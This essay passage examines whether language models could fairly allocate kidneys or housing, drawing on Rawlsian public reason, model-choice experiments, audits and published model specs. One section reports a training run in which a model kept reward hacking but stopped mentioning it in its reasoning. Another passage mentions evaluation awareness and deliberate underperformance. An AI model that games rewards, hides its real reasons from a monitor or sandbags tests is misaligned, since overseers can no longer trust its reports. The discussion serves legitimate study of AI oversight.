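One set of experiments, on donor kidneys, does involve need and desert. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models choices that earlier researchers had given to people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each choice was between two patients who could both use the only available kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking before diagnosis, and number of dependent relatives.

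Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. They were less reliable about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred the patient with fewer.

The differences between people and models grew when criteria conflicted. In a second experiment, 289 people compared eight types of patient. They usually gave age priority over drinking, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other criteria. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

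A steward that put age strictly first would be ranking its criteria much as Rawls ranks his principles. But a society can fully satisfy Rawls's first principles and move on to the next, while a preference for younger patients is never fully satisfied. Hardly any two patients on a real waiting list were born on the same day, so the steward would almost never consider how ill anyone was.

The models also faced choices that had divided people in earlier studies. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to time spent waiting. Often, no other factor outweighed a patient's record of serious crimes in the models' choices. Relying on a criminal record is hard to defend publicly, since Rawls excludes distribution by moral worth, and the lung score in the United States gives no points for good character.

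### Is it a fault to be decisive?

In the first kidney experiment, 17.31 per cent of people's answers went against the majority's choice. The figure for the models ranged from 0.24 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, or two answers out of 840, to 6.19 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers then offered the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the cases, while the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

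Dickerson and colleagues regard the models' uniformity as a failure to reflect the range of reasonable views. That criticism is fair for a system meant to simulate a population, but less clearly so for one that allocates kidneys. A steward that gave identical patients different answers one time in six would be treating like cases differently. Much of the variation among people came from disagreement between them, which a society normally settles by adopting one rule.

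Choosing to toss a coin, however, is a judgment that neither claim is clearly stronger. A model that never makes this judgment will write equally confident letters about easy cases and close ones. A patient who lost a close case would get a reason, but she wouldn't learn that many reasonable people would have chosen her. A steward could tell her this without tossing a coin, by stating how much the decision depended on the weights given to the criteria.

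Training helped the models match people's choices more than it helped them predict when people would flip a coin instead. The researchers trained four smaller open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. The accuracy of Qwen 3 14B rose from 58 to 77 per cent. When the models could flip a coin, they began to do so, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had made a choice. They also failed to flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

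A decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about a file, reached 78 per cent accuracy when trained on the same data. If the tree is short, citizens can read all of it. For a choice that depends on three facts about each patient, the language model was no more accurate, so it offered no gain in accuracy to make up for the loss of a readable rule. It might be more accurate where files contain letters, medical notes and unusual circumstances.

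### The same dilemma in three wordings

Public justification also requires a steward to apply its reasons consistently. In *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tested whether models keep to one moral outlook when the wording of a question changes. They wrote four dilemmas and asked three fairly small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) about each in terms of duties, consequences or character, with three wordings for each outlook. Software agents and human annotators then translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked each pair for contradictions.

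The headline contradiction rate of 78 per cent comes from one dilemma, in which a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child must decide whether to lie. When the questions used the language of duty, one of the three outlooks tested, seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted. Across all four dilemmas and all three outlooks, 19 of 108 pairs did, or about 18 per cent.

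The dilemma closest to a steward's work concerned a library system with limited funds that could either expand its busy branches or support its small ones. The answers conflicted in only one of 27 pairs. The two questions in that pair also presented different facts. One included the claim that money for rural branches would do far more good than money for city branches, and the other included the claim that an even split would reduce total library use. Someone who cares about consequences should respond differently to these claims.

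Some of the other contradictions also seem mild. In the dementia case, one answer was that the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and another was that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers counted this as a conflict, though a thoughtful person could say both in one conversation. The study gives some reason to worry about leading questions, but it doesn't show that language models in general contradict themselves most of the time.

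### Reasons that leave out the cause

A language model could give consistent and sensible reasons that are unfaithful, meaning that they aren't what produced its decision. The same training shapes both the decision and the stated reason, and it may reward an explanation that looks good whether or not it is true.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text would be a natural place to look for the real reason for a decision. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that damaged this kind of evidence, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. It penalised the model for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task), and the process that applied the penalty could see the model's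 written reasoning.

Over the course of training, words connected with such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that Google associates with the shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in step with those features, every 100 at the start became about 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

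Google also examined a comparable run in which the written reasoning was no longer visible to that process. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. One small run can't show how often this happens, and the tasks didn't involve allocation.

The result still matters for a steward, because a city would be tempted to do the same thing. Suppose its auditors found that the steward's reasoning referred to applicants' religion, and its engineers trained the steward to avoid such references. The steward might stop using religion in its decisions, or it might keep using religion and just stop mentioning it. Either way, the letters to applicants would look better, and Henning and Langenbach's experiment suggests that applicants would find the decisions fairer.

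### What auditors can check

Auditors can test a model's stated reason with a behavioural audit, in which they alter a file and run the model again, as the city could to find a counterfactual for Petra. If the steward's stated reason for refusing Petra is her savings, auditors can lower the savings in a copy of her file. If the steward still refuses, her savings were not enough to explain the decision. The test can mislead when two grounds would each have been sufficient, since removing either one changes nothing.

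Behavioural audits can also reveal a weighting that nobody wrote down. Dickerson and colleagues used such an audit to find that some models would never let health outweigh age. A city could run the same kind of test before giving a steward any authority, and publish how much weight the steward gives each criterion relative to the others.

An audit cannot cover every possible file, because even twenty yes-or-no facts about a household allow more than a million combinations. Changing a name tests whether the name affects the decision, but a model may infer ethnicity from an address or a school. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Google's report discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

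Interpretability researchers instead search the network's internal activity for patterns that track features such as an applicant's religion, then suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. This could reveal a basis for decisions that the letters never mention. But failing to find such a pattern is weak evidence that none exists, because the network may represent the information in a form the researchers didn't look for. A pattern may also track several things at once, such as living in a poor district and belonging to a minority, so researchers must decide what to call it.

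Either method can help establish which grounds a steward used, but citizens would still have to judge whether those grounds are acceptable.

### Showing that a decision is correct

Some philosophers argued in 2026 that searching for the hidden grounds of an algorithm's decision is mostly misdirected. They think people need to understand why the decision is correct, and that knowing how the algorithm reached it is neither necessary nor very helpful. They imagine pairing an opaque system that makes recommendations with a second system that writes the best argument for each one, even if that argument doesn't describe how the first system worked.

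Algorithms often rely on proxies. One American health system used an algorithm that gave extra care to patients with high predicted medical costs. Researchers could see how the algorithm predicted costs, but this didn't tell them whether the health system should allocate care by cost, need or expected benefit. Among patients with the same predicted cost, the Black patients were sicker than the white patients, so the allocation was unfair if need was the right criterion.

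A second example concerns Dave, a cancer patient from a culture in which sharing food is central to life. Chemotherapy might give him more time but would spoil his enjoyment of food, so palliative care suits his values better. An AI recommends palliative care partly because of his ethnicity, which happens to correlate with those values. Hearing about this correlation would do little to help Dave, who would learn far more from an argument about what he cares about. The philosophers conclude that he has no ground for complaint about how the system worked, because the recommendation was right for him.

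They anticipate the worry that a clever second system could justify any decision. Suppose a bank refuses Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and cites a minimum of 720, but refuses similar white applicants only below 660. Either minimum would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. The philosophers answer that regular audits should compare the bank's justifications, and that this would reveal the two standards. They add, much as Lazar does, that people judge human officials by their stated reasons, not their private thoughts.

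One reason for this view is that a bad decision should be harder to defend without a mistake in fact or logic, which a careful reader may spot. Hidden motives also don't always spoil a human decision. The legislator who thinks idleness is a sin may vote for a weight that others can defend on public grounds.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Dave's case is easier than most of a steward's decisions, because his own values settle which answer is correct. When two people want one flat, reasonable citizens may disagree about the answer, and a system skilled at argument could write a persuasive letter for either person. It might cite waiting time when the winner had waited longer, and risk of homelessness when the winner was at greater risk. Each letter would offer a public reason, but those reasons wouldn't determine who got the flats.

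Comparing the letters would catch some of this, and auditors could do it without looking inside the system. If the steward gives one flat to an applicant who has waited seven years longer than a rival whose risk is 30 points higher, a year of waiting must be worth more than about 4.3 points. If it gives the next flat to an applicant whose risk is 24 points higher than that of a rival who has waited six years longer, a year must be worth less than 4 points. No rule that gives each year of waiting a fixed value in risk points fits both decisions.

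But if the second rival had waited only five years longer, both decisions would fit any rate between about 4.3 and 4.8 points, and the steward could have decided either one by the applicants' religion without contradicting itself. A hidden reason is hardest to detect in close cases, where public reasons constrain the decision least.

The proposal also takes no position on Estlund's condition that a justification be acceptable to all qualified points of view, or on whether political decisions need reasons that every reasonable person can share. A steward that persuaded a devout majority with excellent theological arguments would explain to them why its decisions were correct, but it would fail the test of public reason because some reasonable people could not accept those arguments.

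Even when a steward offers an acceptable reason for a decision, its actual reason matters because it can affect later decisions. If a steward gives a flat to the right family because of their surname, the family and the other applicants may have no complaint about the result, but a system that uses surnames will eventually give a flat to the wrong family. Auditors therefore need to know the actual reason as evidence of the rule the steward follows.

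The proposal also assumes that a person receives the recommendation, reads the argument and decides. An official who does this honestly can adopt the argument as her own reason, and so meet Rawls's requirement of sincerity. She can also reject the recommendation when the argument is weak. If a steward decides by itself, nobody adopts the argument as their own reason or rejects a weak one. The proposal therefore makes a good case for using language models as advisers and a weaker case for giving them authority.

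### Standards that companies publish

Companies that build language models have begun to publish the standards they want the models to meet. These documents could serve as a public statement of a steward's principles, which citizens could read before the steward makes any decision.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour and hopes for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026 with five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and supporting human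 agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves.

As that summary describes them, none of the five values is a principle for dividing something among people with competing claims. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, but applicants for the same flat have conflicting intentions. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In a housing office, the city would presumably be the developer and a clerk the user. The applicants would be affected by the model's work and owed honesty and care, but they would have no say over the criteria. Even if they were users, they couldn't instruct the model to give them the flat.

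Publishing the Model Spec allows outsiders to criticise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have several features pointing to the same answer, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. This would be a serious gap in a steward's standards, which need to guide hard choices as well as easy ones, such as whether to house a homeless family before a person with two houses.

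Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly gives reasons for how Claude should act, sets firm rules for a few high-stakes matters, and generally puts supporting human oversight of AI ahead of other aims. It comes closest to the question of fairness among people who disagree in its guidance that, where ethical traditions conflict, Claude should favour cooperation, compromise and conduct that a wide range of people could accept.

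That resembles Rawls's idea of fair terms of cooperation, but it is an instruction about character and gives no weighting. Two stewards could both sincerely try to act in ways that most people could accept and still value a year in the queue differently. Both documents also come from companies, which may have consulted widely, but the people a steward would govern did not authorise those companies and can't vote them out. By Lazar's standards, a company could have an excellent constitution and still lack proper authority. A published standard also describes the behaviour its makers want, and training can produce different behaviour, as Google's small run did.

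### A constitution written by citizens

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri has proposed "public constitutional AI", in which citizens deliberate about the principles and write the constitution themselves. Special courts would apply it to disputed cases, and developers would use the courts' rulings in training. A constitution written this way would give a steward's criteria more authority than a company's document can. Bell and colleagues' lists of principles, drawn from people's explanations, could give citizens a first draft to discuss.

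Having citizens write the text wouldn't make every provision acceptable. A majority could write its religion into it, so citizens would still need limits like those Rawls places on constitutional essentials. Writing the text also wouldn't settle how much weight each criterion gets, which citizens might leave to the model.

The rulings could help more than the principles here. If a court publicly decided that seven extra years of waiting did not outweigh 30 points of risk, and explained why, later applicants could cite the ruling and auditors could test the steward on the same case. The hard cases that Mowshowitz finds missing from OpenAI's document would be the most useful to decide, because each ruling on a close case narrows the range of weights a steward could use to disguise a decision made on other grounds.
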